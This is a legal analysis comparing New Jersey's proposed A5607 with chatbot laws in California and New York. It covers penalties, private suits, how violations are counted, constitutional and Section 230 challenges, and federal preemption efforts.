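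## Who can enforce each measure and what violations cost

Under A5607, a provider would owe $5,000 for each violation, and users could sue over some violations for at least that amount. Of the enacted laws, only Adam's Law provides for both civil penalties, which go to the government, and private suits. SB 243 provides only for private suits, and New York's two laws leave enforcement to the attorney general.

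| Measure | Public enforcer | Civil penalty | What users can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A5607 | Attorney general | $5,000 per violation | The greater of actual damages or $5,000 per violation, for certain provisions |
| SB 243 | None named | None | The greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation |
| Adam's Law | Attorney general, district attorneys, some county and city lawyers | Up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation, $15,000 for an intentional one | Actual damages, for certain provisions |
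| Article 47 | Attorney general | Up to $15,000 per day | Nothing |
| S9051B | Attorney general | Up to $25,000 per violation | Nothing directly |

### Penalties and suits under A5607

The official statement that Pizarro reprints lists a civil penalty of $5,000, apparently a fixed amount. The California and New York laws set maximums, so a judge can impose less. The statement doesn't specify who would collect the penalty, but it is presumably the attorney general, who could also seek an injunction, a court order to stop the violation. The January template by Winters and colleagues would also let district attorneys and municipalities sue, but the statement mentions neither.

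Users could sue in Superior Court over "certain provisions", which the statement does not list. The template allows these suits only over Section 2, which contains the data rules, and Section 3, which contains the ban on posing as a licensed professional and the notice that a chatbot is not human. If New Jersey kept this limit, a user could sue a provider that sold her chats, but only the state could act against one that skipped its monthly risk assessment. Injury suits under the bill's product liability clause are separate.

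According to the official statement, a user who wins would receive the greater of actual damages or $5,000 per violation, plus attorneys' fees and court costs. Giella lists the same remedies without the $5,000 alternative, probably to shorten the description. The statement is the better source because it accompanies the bill, and the template contains the same $5,000 alternative for data violations. The $5,000 matters because a user whose chats helped a company choose a shoe ad has usually lost no money, so almost nobody would sue over the data rules for actual damages alone.

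It is less clear what harm a user would have to prove. The template declares that any violation of Section 2 or 3 is itself an "injury in fact", so a user could argue that the misuse of her chats was harm enough. The official statement does not mention that declaration and refers to a user "who has been harmed by a violation". If the bill lacks the declaration, New Jersey courts might well require proof of harm beyond the violation itself. In *Spade v. Select Comfort* (2018), the state's Supreme Court considered a consumer law that gives "aggrieved" customers at least $100 when a contract contains illegal terms. It held that customers had to show some harm from those terms, though not necessarily a financial loss.

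A5607 may also omit three of the template's provisions on damages: punitive damages for reckless and knowing violations, an inflation adjustment to the $5,000, and a $5,000 limit on total statutory damages for all violations of Section 3. None of these appears in the statement. Without the limit, A5607 would be harsher than the template toward a provider that repeatedly left out a notice.

### Remedies in California

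Under the enforcement section reproduced in AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*, a person who suffers "injury in fact" from a violation can seek an injunction, damages of at least $1,000 per violation, and reasonable attorney's fees and costs. Injury in fact means a real and personal harm, which need not be financial. A man who believed for months that he was writing to a woman, and was devastated to learn otherwise, could probably show it, but a user who always knew she was talking to software probably could not, even if the operator should have displayed a notice.

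SB 243 names no public enforcer, but California's Unfair Competition Law lets public prosecutors seek up to $2,500 for each unlawful business practice, and a violation of SB 243 would ordinarily count as one.

Adam's Law has its own penalties, in section 21816 of the text GovBuddy reproduces. They require at least negligence, so an operator that broke a rule despite taking reasonable care would owe no penalty. The prosecutor's office that brings a case keeps the penalty, which gives local prosecutors a reason to take cases. The law expressly allows only the attorney general to seek an injunction.

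A child who suffers "actual harm" can also sue, but only over these duties:

- the crisis protocol;
- usage reminders and other protective design features;
- the default settings that only a parent can change;
- the notice that the child is interacting with AI;
- reasonable measures against the 14 listed kinds of chatbot behavior.

The private right to sue does not cover age assurance, risk assessments, audits, or the limits on advertising and children's data. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress. A parent can sue only on the child's behalf, so the provision is narrower than the private right of redress for harmed families that a California State Senate press release described. Parents seeking compensation for their own losses would have to rely on other law, such as wrongful death law.

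Earlier versions would also have let children recover punitive damages. Successive summaries collected by CalMatters (2026) show that legislators removed this provision before passage.

Adam's Law weakens the private remedy for children in one respect. Until the end of 2026, a minor harmed by a missing break reminder can claim at least $1,000 under SB 243. Adam's Law replaces the reminder requirement with a duty that allows claims only for actual damages, so a teenager whose only harm was staying up too late would have little to claim. The $1,000 minimum will still apply, for both children and adults, to the remaining parts of SB 243, such as the crisis protocol.

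### Remedies in New York

*Section 1703* (New York State Senate, 2025) lets the attorney general ask a court to stop a violation of Article 47 and impose penalties of up to $15,000 per day. The money goes to the state's suicide prevention fund. The attorney general does not have to show that a missing protocol or notice hurt anyone.

S9051B gives the attorney general much more to work with. The enforcement section of New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) allows:

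- injunctions, including against a company that is only "about to" violate the law;
- restitution of money or property obtained through a violation;
- surrender of profits, including destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it;
- damages caused by the violation;
- civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

Having to destroy a model could cost a large developer far more than a fine. But this remedy applies only when data was obtained unlawfully, and S9051B mostly regulates what a chatbot outputs and how it uses what a minor has said. A company that lawfully collected a minor's words and then used them in a forbidden way could argue that it doesn't have to destroy its model.

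A court can also hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they structured themselves to avoid liability and that structure would make it harder to collect what is owed. This should make it more difficult for a company to avoid paying by putting a risky companion app in a subsidiary with no money.

The New York bill originally let affected users sue violators, according to the January announcement on the New York State Senate website. The Business Council warned that private suits with punitive damages would create "unquantifiable litigation risk". The final text does not provide for private suits. Bloomberg Government described the attorney general as enforcing the law on behalf of harmed users, and restitution could return a family's subscription fees. But the law does not specify whether damages recovered by the attorney general must go to harmed users.

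### What counts as one violation

The stated amounts in these measures range from $1,000 to $25,000, but how a court counts violations can change the total far more. For example, Illinois's biometric privacy law sets damages of $1,000 or $5,000 per violation. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that a company violated the law every time it scanned a worker's fingerprint without proper consent, not just the first time. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to about 9,500 workers. In 2024, the legislature limited each person to one recovery for repeated scans.

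A5607 raises the same problem. The official statement refers to "each violation", but neither it nor the template defines a violation. If a provider used a woman's chats to choose 20 ads, that might count as one violation, 20, or one for each day it did so. The template forbids certain uses of "a user's chat log", which suggests at least one violation per user. The template limits damages under Section 3, which shows that its drafters saw how quickly notices could multiply, but it sets no such limit for data violations.

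The four enacted laws are only somewhat clearer:

- **SB 243** does not define a violation. Each plaintiff sues for their own injury, so the count is at least one per successful plaintiff. An operator that omitted 30 notices might owe that person $1,000 or $30,000.
- **Adam's Law** counts each affected child, which settles the most important question. It does not specify whether a failure that lasts a month is one violation or several.
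- **Article 47** sets its maximum "per day for a violation". The attorney general could argue that each user who misses a notice is a separate violation, but the wording fits a single continuing failure better.
- **S9051B** does not define a violation. It forbids providing unsafe features "to a covered user", which favors counting users. But it defines those features as parts of a chatbot's design, so a company could argue that one bad feature is one violation.

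In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), a case about deceptive encyclopedia sales, the California Supreme Court counted violations by the number of people who heard the false statements, not by the number of statements. A court could apply the same method to SB 243, although *Jayhill* concerned civil penalties rather than private damages.

Legislators can avoid the dispute by defining what counts as one violation. New York's law on social media companies' terms of service sets a penalty "per violation per day" and lists the failures that count for each day (New York State Senate, *Violations and remedies*). New Jersey's A2710, a bill on simulated AI relationships, would count each instance of designing, developing, marketing or offering a prohibited simulation as a separate violation, according to BillTrack50. A5607's sponsors could add a similar sentence in the Appropriations Committee.

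### One app, 10,000 users and 30 days

Suppose that A5607 has become law with the template's advertising rule, all five measures are in effect, and two things go wrong with a companion app in September 2027, each for 30 days. A software error removes the notice that the companion is not human. The app also begins choosing ads based on what each user said the day before about personal matters, such as health or family.

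In each state, the app has 10,000 users, who each have one conversation a day. The companion is lifelike enough to mislead a reasonable person, so SB 243 requires a notice. The company has checked ages properly and knows that 1,000 of the users are under 18. The table gives the maximum for the mistake named in each row. For private suits, that is the total if every user sues and proves the necessary harm.

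| Measure and mistake | One violation by the company | One per person | One per person per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A5607, civil penalty for the ads | $5,000 | $50 million | $1.5 billion |
| A5607, users' suits over the ads | Does not apply | $50 million | $1.5 billion |
| SB 243, users' suits over the notice | Does not apply | $10 million | $300 million |
| Article 47, penalty for the notice | $450,000, at $15,000 a day | Does not apply | $4.5 billion |
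| Adam's Law, penalty for negligent ads to children | Does not apply | $5 million | $150 million |
| S9051B, penalty for using minors' earlier disclosures | $25,000 | $25 million | $750 million |

Which law is strictest depends on how violations are counted. If the whole failure counts as one violation, A5607's civil penalty is $5,000, far below the $450,000 under New York's Article 47. If each user counts as one violation, the A5607 penalty is $50 million, and users could claim another $50 million.

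The most natural readings are one violation per user for A5607's advertising rule and one per day for New York's Article 47. The case for a per-day count is weak under California's SB 243, which does not require a daily notice as Article 47 does (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702*, 2025). The billion-dollar totals are mathematically possible but unlikely, and a judge could set a much lower amount under the New York and California penalty provisions.

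The totals also depend on the assumptions about people. If only 200 of the 10,000 Californians could show injury in fact, the $10 million would shrink to $200,000. Under S9051B, if the operator had not checked ages, all 10,000 users could count and the per-person maximum would rise to $250 million. Under Adam's Law, the maximum for deliberately targeting the ads would be $15 million instead of $5 million. The children could not sue over the ads under the data rules, but in-chat ads that break those rules are also among the 14 listed behaviors, so a child who suffered actual harm from one could sue on that basis.

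### Class actions and arbitration clauses

Few people would hire a lawyer to sue for SB 243's $1,000 minimum, even with a chance of recovering the fees. A class action could make that minimum a serious threat by letting one person sue on behalf of many, but the members' claims must have enough in common. Whether the app displayed its notice is a question common to all of them, but a court could still refuse to certify a class because whether each user was misled and hurt is an individual question. Claims for a child's serious emotional distress under Adam's Law would be even harder to combine.

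A5607's data rules are better suited to class actions, because a company's own records could show whose chats it sold or used for ads. This depends partly on whether New Jersey kept the template's declaration that a violation is itself an injury. If users have to prove further harm, courts would again have to decide questions specific to each user.

Companies can usually move a class action worth more than $5 million to federal court. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that every class member needs a concrete harm to recover damages there, and that legislators cannot create one simply by declaring it. A federal court that found no such harm would normally send the case back to state court, where different rules apply. The template's declaration would therefore help plaintiffs most in New Jersey state courts.

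Arbitration clauses may be a bigger obstacle. Many consumer services require users to take disputes to a private arbitrator individually rather than as a class. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court held that federal law overrides a state rule against these class action waivers. Neither SB 243's enforcement section nor the official statement of A5607 addresses arbitration clauses.

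Users still have some ways around arbitration clauses. In *Atalese v. U.S. Legal Services Group* (2014), New Jersey's Supreme Court refused to enforce a clause that did not clearly explain that the customer was giving up the right to go to court. Minors can often cancel their contracts, though courts have disagreed about whether a teenager who keeps using a service can escape its arbitration clause. Lawyers can also file thousands of individual arbitrations at once. Companies often have to pay a fee for each, and a $5,000 minimum under A5607 would make this tactic more attractive.

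S9051B voids contract terms that waive or hinder the enforcement of liability under it, or that shift that liability to someone in exchange for using the product. This provision would have mattered most to users when the bill still let them sue. Now it mainly prevents a company from using its terms of service to make someone else, such as a parent, reimburse it for a penalty. Public enforcers do not need the provision to avoid arbitration, because an agreement between a company and its users does not bind the government.

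## Whether the Constitution and federal law allow these measures

The First Amendment is the main legal threat to all five measures. New York's S9051B is the most exposed because it bars chatbots from saying particular things to minors, while A5607 would mostly regulate data and make companies pay for injuries. Arguments based on Section 230 and interstate commerce look weaker. Congress could pass a law overriding the measures but has not.

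As of early December 2026, no company or trade group appears to have sued to block SB 243, Adam's Law, Article 47 or S9051B, and A5607 is not yet law. The best guidance therefore comes from lawsuits over other state technology laws, most of them about social media.

### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

If a law restricts speech because of its content, the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. Few laws pass this test. A law that affects speech regardless of its content must serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. The First Amendment places few limits on a law that regulates only conduct that isn't expressive.

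Character.AI argued in the first of the chatbot injury suits that the First Amendment barred all the claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. Part of the argument is that users have a right to receive information regardless of who or what wrote it. *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), a paper from the think tank TechFreedom, says courts can acknowledge a family's tragedy "without abandoning First Amendment principles", as the Supreme Court has done in other cases about disturbing speech.

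The opposing argument is that speech needs a speaker with something to express, and a model produces its sentences by calculating likely words that nobody at the company chose or even read. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway found this persuasive enough that she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that Character.AI's output was speech, although she let the company invoke its users' rights. The case then settled.

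Courts will probably treat much of what chatbots write as protected speech. The Supreme Court protected video games in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), although players partly determine what happens in them. Developers also decide which subjects a model will discuss and how, much as an editor does. If output is speech, the next question is whether a rule restricts it because of its content.

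### A5607's liability and data rules

A5607's liability clause does not mention any particular topic or opinion. It would apply to a chatbot that gives a wrong dosage and to one whose software leaks a user's address to a stalker. Supporters can therefore present it as ordinary injury law, which also applies to other products, such as chargers.

Many chatbot injuries come from words, which raises a First Amendment difficulty. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court held that damages in a private suit can restrict speech just as a criminal penalty can. Ten years later, in *Gertz v. Robert Welch*, it held that states may not impose liability without fault even for defamatory falsehoods. A provider could argue that A5607 imposes such liability by making it pay for a harmful sentence even if it took all reasonable care. It could also argue that it would respond by making its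 chatbot refuse to discuss medicines or suicide at all.

This objection to the clause is serious, especially if courts read the clause as requiring no defect, but it is more likely to limit the clause than to defeat it. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court made it hard to strike down a whole law in advance by requiring the challenger to show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. A5607 has many applications that don't depend on any message, such as a missing age check or a security failure, so companies would probably have to raise the First Amendment as a defense in individual suits. That defense would be weak for a retailer whose assistant misstated the dosage of its own painkillers, and much stronger for a company whose general assistant had discussed the ethics of suicide with an adult.

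The data rules face a different precedent, *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that kept drug companies from using pharmacy records to market to doctors. Vermont let researchers and others use the same records, so the Court concluded that the state was targeting marketers' speech rather than protecting privacy. A5607's advertising rule is open to a similar challenge because it would let a provider use a chat to answer the user but not to choose an ad.

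New Jersey could reply that its bill limits training, sale and retention as well as advertising, which makes it look much more like a general privacy policy than Vermont's law did. The ban on selling chat logs applies to every buyer, whatever the buyer wants to say. This argument is weaker for the parts of the template that apply even when users consent. Under the test for commercial speech, a restriction may not be more extensive than necessary, and a company would argue that New Jersey could protect users just as well by requiring companies to ask them first. If the sponsors let adults consent to targeted ads, the rule would protect users somewhat less but be much easier to defend.

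The rule on professional advice is mostly safe from constitutional challenge, since states may ban misleading advertising. It is more vulnerable when applied to true claims, such as a clinic's statement that its doctors check the chatbot's answers.

### New York's bans on particular outputs

Under most of S9051B, judging whether a chatbot has broken the law requires reading what it wrote. For example, a chatbot may say "Saturn is the sixth planet" but not "I love Saturn". That is close to the textbook definition of a content-based rule, although the law describes the barred outputs as "design features".

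The best precedent for a challenger is *Brown*, which struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The Court held that children have First Amendment rights too and that a state has no general power to decide which ideas may reach them. It found California's evidence insufficient because the studies showed at most a correlation between violent games and aggression. New York would need stronger evidence than surveys of how many teenagers use companion chatbots. It would have to connect simulated affection or flattery with actual harm and explain why a milder rule would not be enough. Vague wording would weaken its case further, because the Constitution requires greater clarity when a law restricts speech.

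New York's best reply is that a chatbot pretending to be a friend is deceiving a customer, and that the First Amendment has never protected commercial deception. The law does not restrict adults once the operator has checked their age, and minors can still ask about any subject. The argument is strong for a companion that tells a 12-year-old it is a real girl who will be lonely without her, but weak for a chatbot that gives an opinion about a novel because a student asked for one.

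A court could therefore block the bans on personal opinions and flattery and leave the bans on the rest of the twelve features in force. The state could easily defend the bans on helping with self-harm and on sexual material involving minors. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld age checks for pornography sites under the more lenient test. *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*, by the digital rights group Public Knowledge, accepts age limits for erotic chatbots on this basis but opposes broad age restrictions because chatbots also have "positive expressive potential".

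Adam's Law has a similar problem with its 14 listed behaviors, though it requires only reasonable measures against them. Its session limits, notification settings and memory defaults are easier to defend because they do not depend on what the chatbot writes. Parents can also lift them, which makes them less restrictive than a flat ban.

Even SB 243's crisis protocol raises a speech issue. If the law required operators to block all discussion of suicide, including with a grieving adult, it would probably be too broad. A court could avoid the problem by reading SB 243 to require only protection and referral, which is all Article 47 requires.

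### Notices as compelled speech

The First Amendment also limits what a state can force a company to say. States may generally require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services, as long as the disclosure is reasonable and not unduly burdensome. They have much less freedom to make a company deliver a contested message.

FIRE, a free-speech organization, objects to the reminders and crisis protocols that New York requires and compares them with earlier attempts to regulate social media. The comparison is weak for the reminders, because they tell users they are talking to an AI, a fact that hardly any company disputes. SB 243's warning that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors is more vulnerable to a legal challenge because it is a judgment about the product, though it is mild and Anthropic already publishes a similar statement.

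If A5607 kept the template's hourly notice, the notice would also be accurate, but a company could argue that it is unduly burdensome because it would repeatedly interrupt programmers' work without giving them new information.

### Rulings on comparable state laws

Courts have reached different results on laws about online design, warnings and children:

- **November 6, 2025:** A federal judge temporarily blocked a Colorado law requiring social media sites to show state-approved warnings, according to NetChoice (2025), which had brought the suit.
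- **December 15, 2025:** A federal judge blocked Arkansas Act 901, which barred social media platforms from using features they know can be harmful. Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025) reports that the judge found it likely to prohibit a substantial amount of protected speech.
- **June 2026:** The federal appeals court for Ohio sided with the state on its law restricting minors' use of social media. Mike Masnick, who writes for the technology blog Techdirt, criticized the ruling as a product of moral panic.
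- **August 5, 2026:** Judge Edward Davila refused to block California's limits on personalized social media feeds for minors. In his *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), he rejected requests from TikTok, Meta and YouTube, which had argued that the limits burdened their own speech and their users'.
- **September 4, 2026:** A federal judge in Minnesota refused to block a ban on AI tools that "nudify" pictures of people. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that xAI appealed the same day.

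The Arkansas and California rulings are the most useful pair for assessing chatbot laws. Arkansas prohibited any feature a platform knew could cause certain harms, so a platform might have to suppress a lot of lawful material to be sure of complying. California regulated one way of selecting posts, regardless of what they said. The parts of Adam's Law that turn off memory and notifications resemble California's feed rule. S9051B is more specific than the Arkansas act, but it targets content more directly than the feed rule does. New Jersey would move closer to the Arkansas approach if it added the June template's duty to disable features that create an unreasonable risk of harm to minors.

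The Minnesota case is the only one of the five about generative AI, but the judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the First Amendment. He denied the injunction mainly because xAI had waited about three months after the law passed before suing. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that he also found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favored the state. A similar delay could count against a company that wants to stop S9051B before January 1.

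Rulings in two pending lawsuits over social media warning laws could affect the suitability warning in SB 243. Bilyk (2026), in *‘No 1st Amend exception for CA’*, reports an October suit against California's law, AB 56. On November 13, NetChoice sued over New York's version, arguing that it will force websites to act as the state's mouthpieces (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*).

NetChoice has also challenged New York's SAFE for Kids Act, according to *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws* (Dickerson, 2026). That suit matters more for S9051B because the bill borrows its permitted age-checking methods from rules under the act. If a court blocked those rules, S9051B's own fallback requirements would presumably apply, but operators would face the same arguments over whether adults must prove their age to use a lawful service.

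### Section 230 and text that a model writes

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from liability for what others post on them. Courts may not treat a service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". For example, a person defamed in a Facebook post can generally sue whoever wrote it, but not Facebook. Section 230 also overrides inconsistent state law.

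A chatbot company would argue that its model only rearranges what others supplied. The training text came from millions of writers, the user wrote the prompt, and the answer might do little more than summarize someone's website. Courts have usually protected search engines, which also display summaries and excerpts.

The statute's definitions make this argument hard to win. An information content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, and the company that builds and runs a chatbot is at least partly responsible for the new sentences it generates. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court denied a housing site protection for answers that the site had required users to give, because the site had helped develop them. A company whose chatbot writes the entire answer contributes more than the housing site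 did.

Public Knowledge thinks Section 230 does not shield generative AI, though it considers the question unsettled. Character.AI did not invoke Section 230 when it asked the court to dismiss *Garcia*. A Section 230 defense is also hard to combine with the First Amendment argument, because a company that calls a chatbot's output its own speech can hardly claim that someone else provided it.

In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey held that TikTok's recommendations of other people's videos were TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 did not protect them. A chatbot that writes its own text would have a weaker claim to protection than TikTok did. Courts elsewhere have given platforms more protection. Public Knowledge notes that in the federal social media addiction litigation in California, the judge held that Section 230 barred claims about features that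 publish users' posts.

Of the five measures, A5607 is the most vulnerable to the argument that someone else provided the harmful text, because it covers distributors. An app store that carries a companion app could plausibly make that argument, since it neither writes the app's conversations nor runs the model. A platform that hosts characters written by its users could make it about a character's description, but not about the replies its own model generates.

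The data rules and notices are legally safer. A rule against selling chat logs does not treat a provider as a publisher, and neither do age checks, audits or time limits.

### Interstate commerce and the patchwork objection

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts infer from this that states may not burden that commerce too heavily. A state generally cannot favor its own businesses over those of other states. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a law that treats them alike is still invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

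A provider would argue that it trains one model for the whole country. If New York forbids a chatbot to express opinions to minors, California limits sessions and New Jersey requires monthly assessments, the provider must either build several versions or give everyone the strictest one. A New Jersey statute would then in effect determine what a user in Ohio gets. In 1997, a federal judge in New York accepted a similar argument and blocked the state's ban on sending minors harmful material online.

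The Supreme Court has since made the argument harder to make. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), it rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in tight confinement. Farmers in other states raised nearly all the pork and would have to change their practices, but the Court still let the ban stand. A company that wants to sell in a state usually has to follow that state's rules, even if a single national rule would be cheaper.

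Companies can also vary chatbots by state more easily than farmers can vary how they raise pigs. A company can give its model different instructions for users in New York, turn off memory there, or exclude New Jersey chats from training, without building a separate model. Product liability isn't a new burden either, since manufacturers have long sold the same appliance under 50 states' injury laws.

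None of the five measures favors local companies, so a challenge would depend mostly on the *Pike* test or on the measure's geographic reach. A5607 is the most vulnerable on reach because the template places no geographic limit on users or providers. A federal appeals court held in 2015 that California could not make sellers pay artists a royalty on art sales wholly outside the state. A court could similarly refuse to apply A5607 to a Florida user's conversation with a California company, or it could read the bill as limited to New Jersey. S9051B is the least vulnerable because it covers only users physically in New York.

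Jack Ramirez of the New Jersey Business and Industry Association raised the patchwork objection before an Assembly committee on October 19, the day A5607 passed its committee, but he was speaking about three other AI bills. *Macurdy AI bills draw warnings about costs* (Seewald, 2026) quotes him as saying "we disagree with the concept of patchwork". He was especially concerned about A5275, which would require certain developers to make disclosures to the attorney general. He preferred a uniform federal framework and warned that companies might not offer some products in New Jersey.

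His complaint also applies to A5607. The burden would be greatest for a small company, which would have to learn New Jersey's rules before it had many users there. This burden is a good reason for legislators to align their definitions with other states', but after *Ross* it is a weak constitutional argument.

### The Trump administration's order against state AI laws

Conflicting state law can be overridden by a federal statute or a regulation that a statute authorizes, but a president cannot override SB 243 by executive order alone. Donald Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 11, 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), therefore works mainly by directing federal agencies to pressure the states.

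In January 2026, the Justice Department created an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy. The task force may challenge these laws on interstate commerce grounds, among others. On April 24, the department intervened against a state AI law for the first time, joining xAI's suit over a Colorado law on "algorithmic discrimination" (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026).

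Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that the Justice Department's complaint in that case did not mention the law's effects on other states. This suggests that even the department that houses the task force did not think interstate commerce was its best argument there. According to the same article, Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court decides whether to block it, so the suit has had some effect without a ruling on the law's validity.

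The order also gave the Commerce Department until March 11, 2026, to identify "onerous" state AI laws. The department had not published a list when Jenner & Block wrote about the April intervention. The order has not deterred states. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI, and the governors of California and New York signed their stricter chatbot laws in the autumn.

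Accounts of the order differ on whether it exempts child safety. Moore & Van Allen's *President Trump Takes Aim at State Artificial Intelligence Regulation With Limited Exceptions* presents child safety as one of a few areas where the order does not try to displace state law. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI* says the exemption applies only to section 8, on proposed legislation. The center is right. The order exempts child-safety laws from the administration's proposal to Congress, but it does not stop the task force from suing over them.

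An administration that promises to spare child-safety laws would look inconsistent if it challenged Adam's Law or S9051B. A5607 has less political protection because it covers adults, customer service bots and office tools. SB 243 and Article 47 fall in between, since their crisis protocols cover adults as well as children. The Justice Department does not appear to have sued over any of the four enacted laws.

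### Bills in Congress

Congress could preempt the state measures and has considered several ways to do so. In 2025, the House voted for a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate rejected it.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, put forward a narrower proposal on June 4, 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes it as a discussion draft with a three-year limit. It would bar state laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Most of the rules in the five measures concern how a company offers a chatbot, so they would probably survive. A5607's limits on training are the most likely exception, because training is part of developing a model.

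Later that month, the White House offered a broader trade, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026). It would support the Kids Online Safety Act, federal age verification and a law against unauthorized digital replicas in exchange for blocking state AI laws. The House then passed a package on children's online safety. In the Daily Signal opinion piece *Understanding the Debate Over Online Child Safety* (2026), Joel Thayer wrote that the dispute was now over how far Congress should override the states, and that "broader preemption demands broader federal protections". By that standard, a federal law that required only AI notices would provide too little protection to justify preempting S9051B.

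In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, allow the federal government to block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Its effect on state chatbot laws would depend on how the final text defines a state AI law and whether it exempts child safety laws or ordinary injury suits. An exemption for child safety alone would protect much of Adam's Law and S9051B but little of A5607.

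None of these proposals appears to have become law, and any that do not pass by early January will lapse with the current Congress. Democrats will then hold majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trump could still veto bills they pass, so a law overriding the states would probably need support from both parties.

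### The federal People-First Chatbot Act

The federal bill that Representative Foushee introduced in July would apply most of the template's rules nationwide. It would let an injured user recover actual damages even from a provider that had exercised all reasonable care. The Federal Trade Commission would write the detailed rules within a year and share enforcement with the states.

This bill is harsher than A5607 on some points. A user could claim up to $10,000 for each data violation, compared with $5,000 in New Jersey. If a provider left a harmful feature on for a minor, the minimum would be $50,000, or $250,000 if a "covered harm" resulted. Users could have their chats deleted on request, and a business that used a chatbot for customer service would have to transfer callers to a human in the United States if they asked. But the bill excludes chatbots that give only limited replies and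 cannot respond outside a narrow purpose, so most of it might not apply to a simple hotel chatbot.

The bill's duties and enforcement sections do not override state law, and the bill expressly preserves a user's other remedies. A provider could comply with both its five-year limit on keeping chats and New Jersey's two-year limit by deleting them after two years.

A federal statute would avoid two of the objections to A5607. Congress may regulate interstate commerce directly, and it can create liability despite Section 230, which overrides inconsistent state laws. The First Amendment would apply to Congress just as it does to New Jersey.
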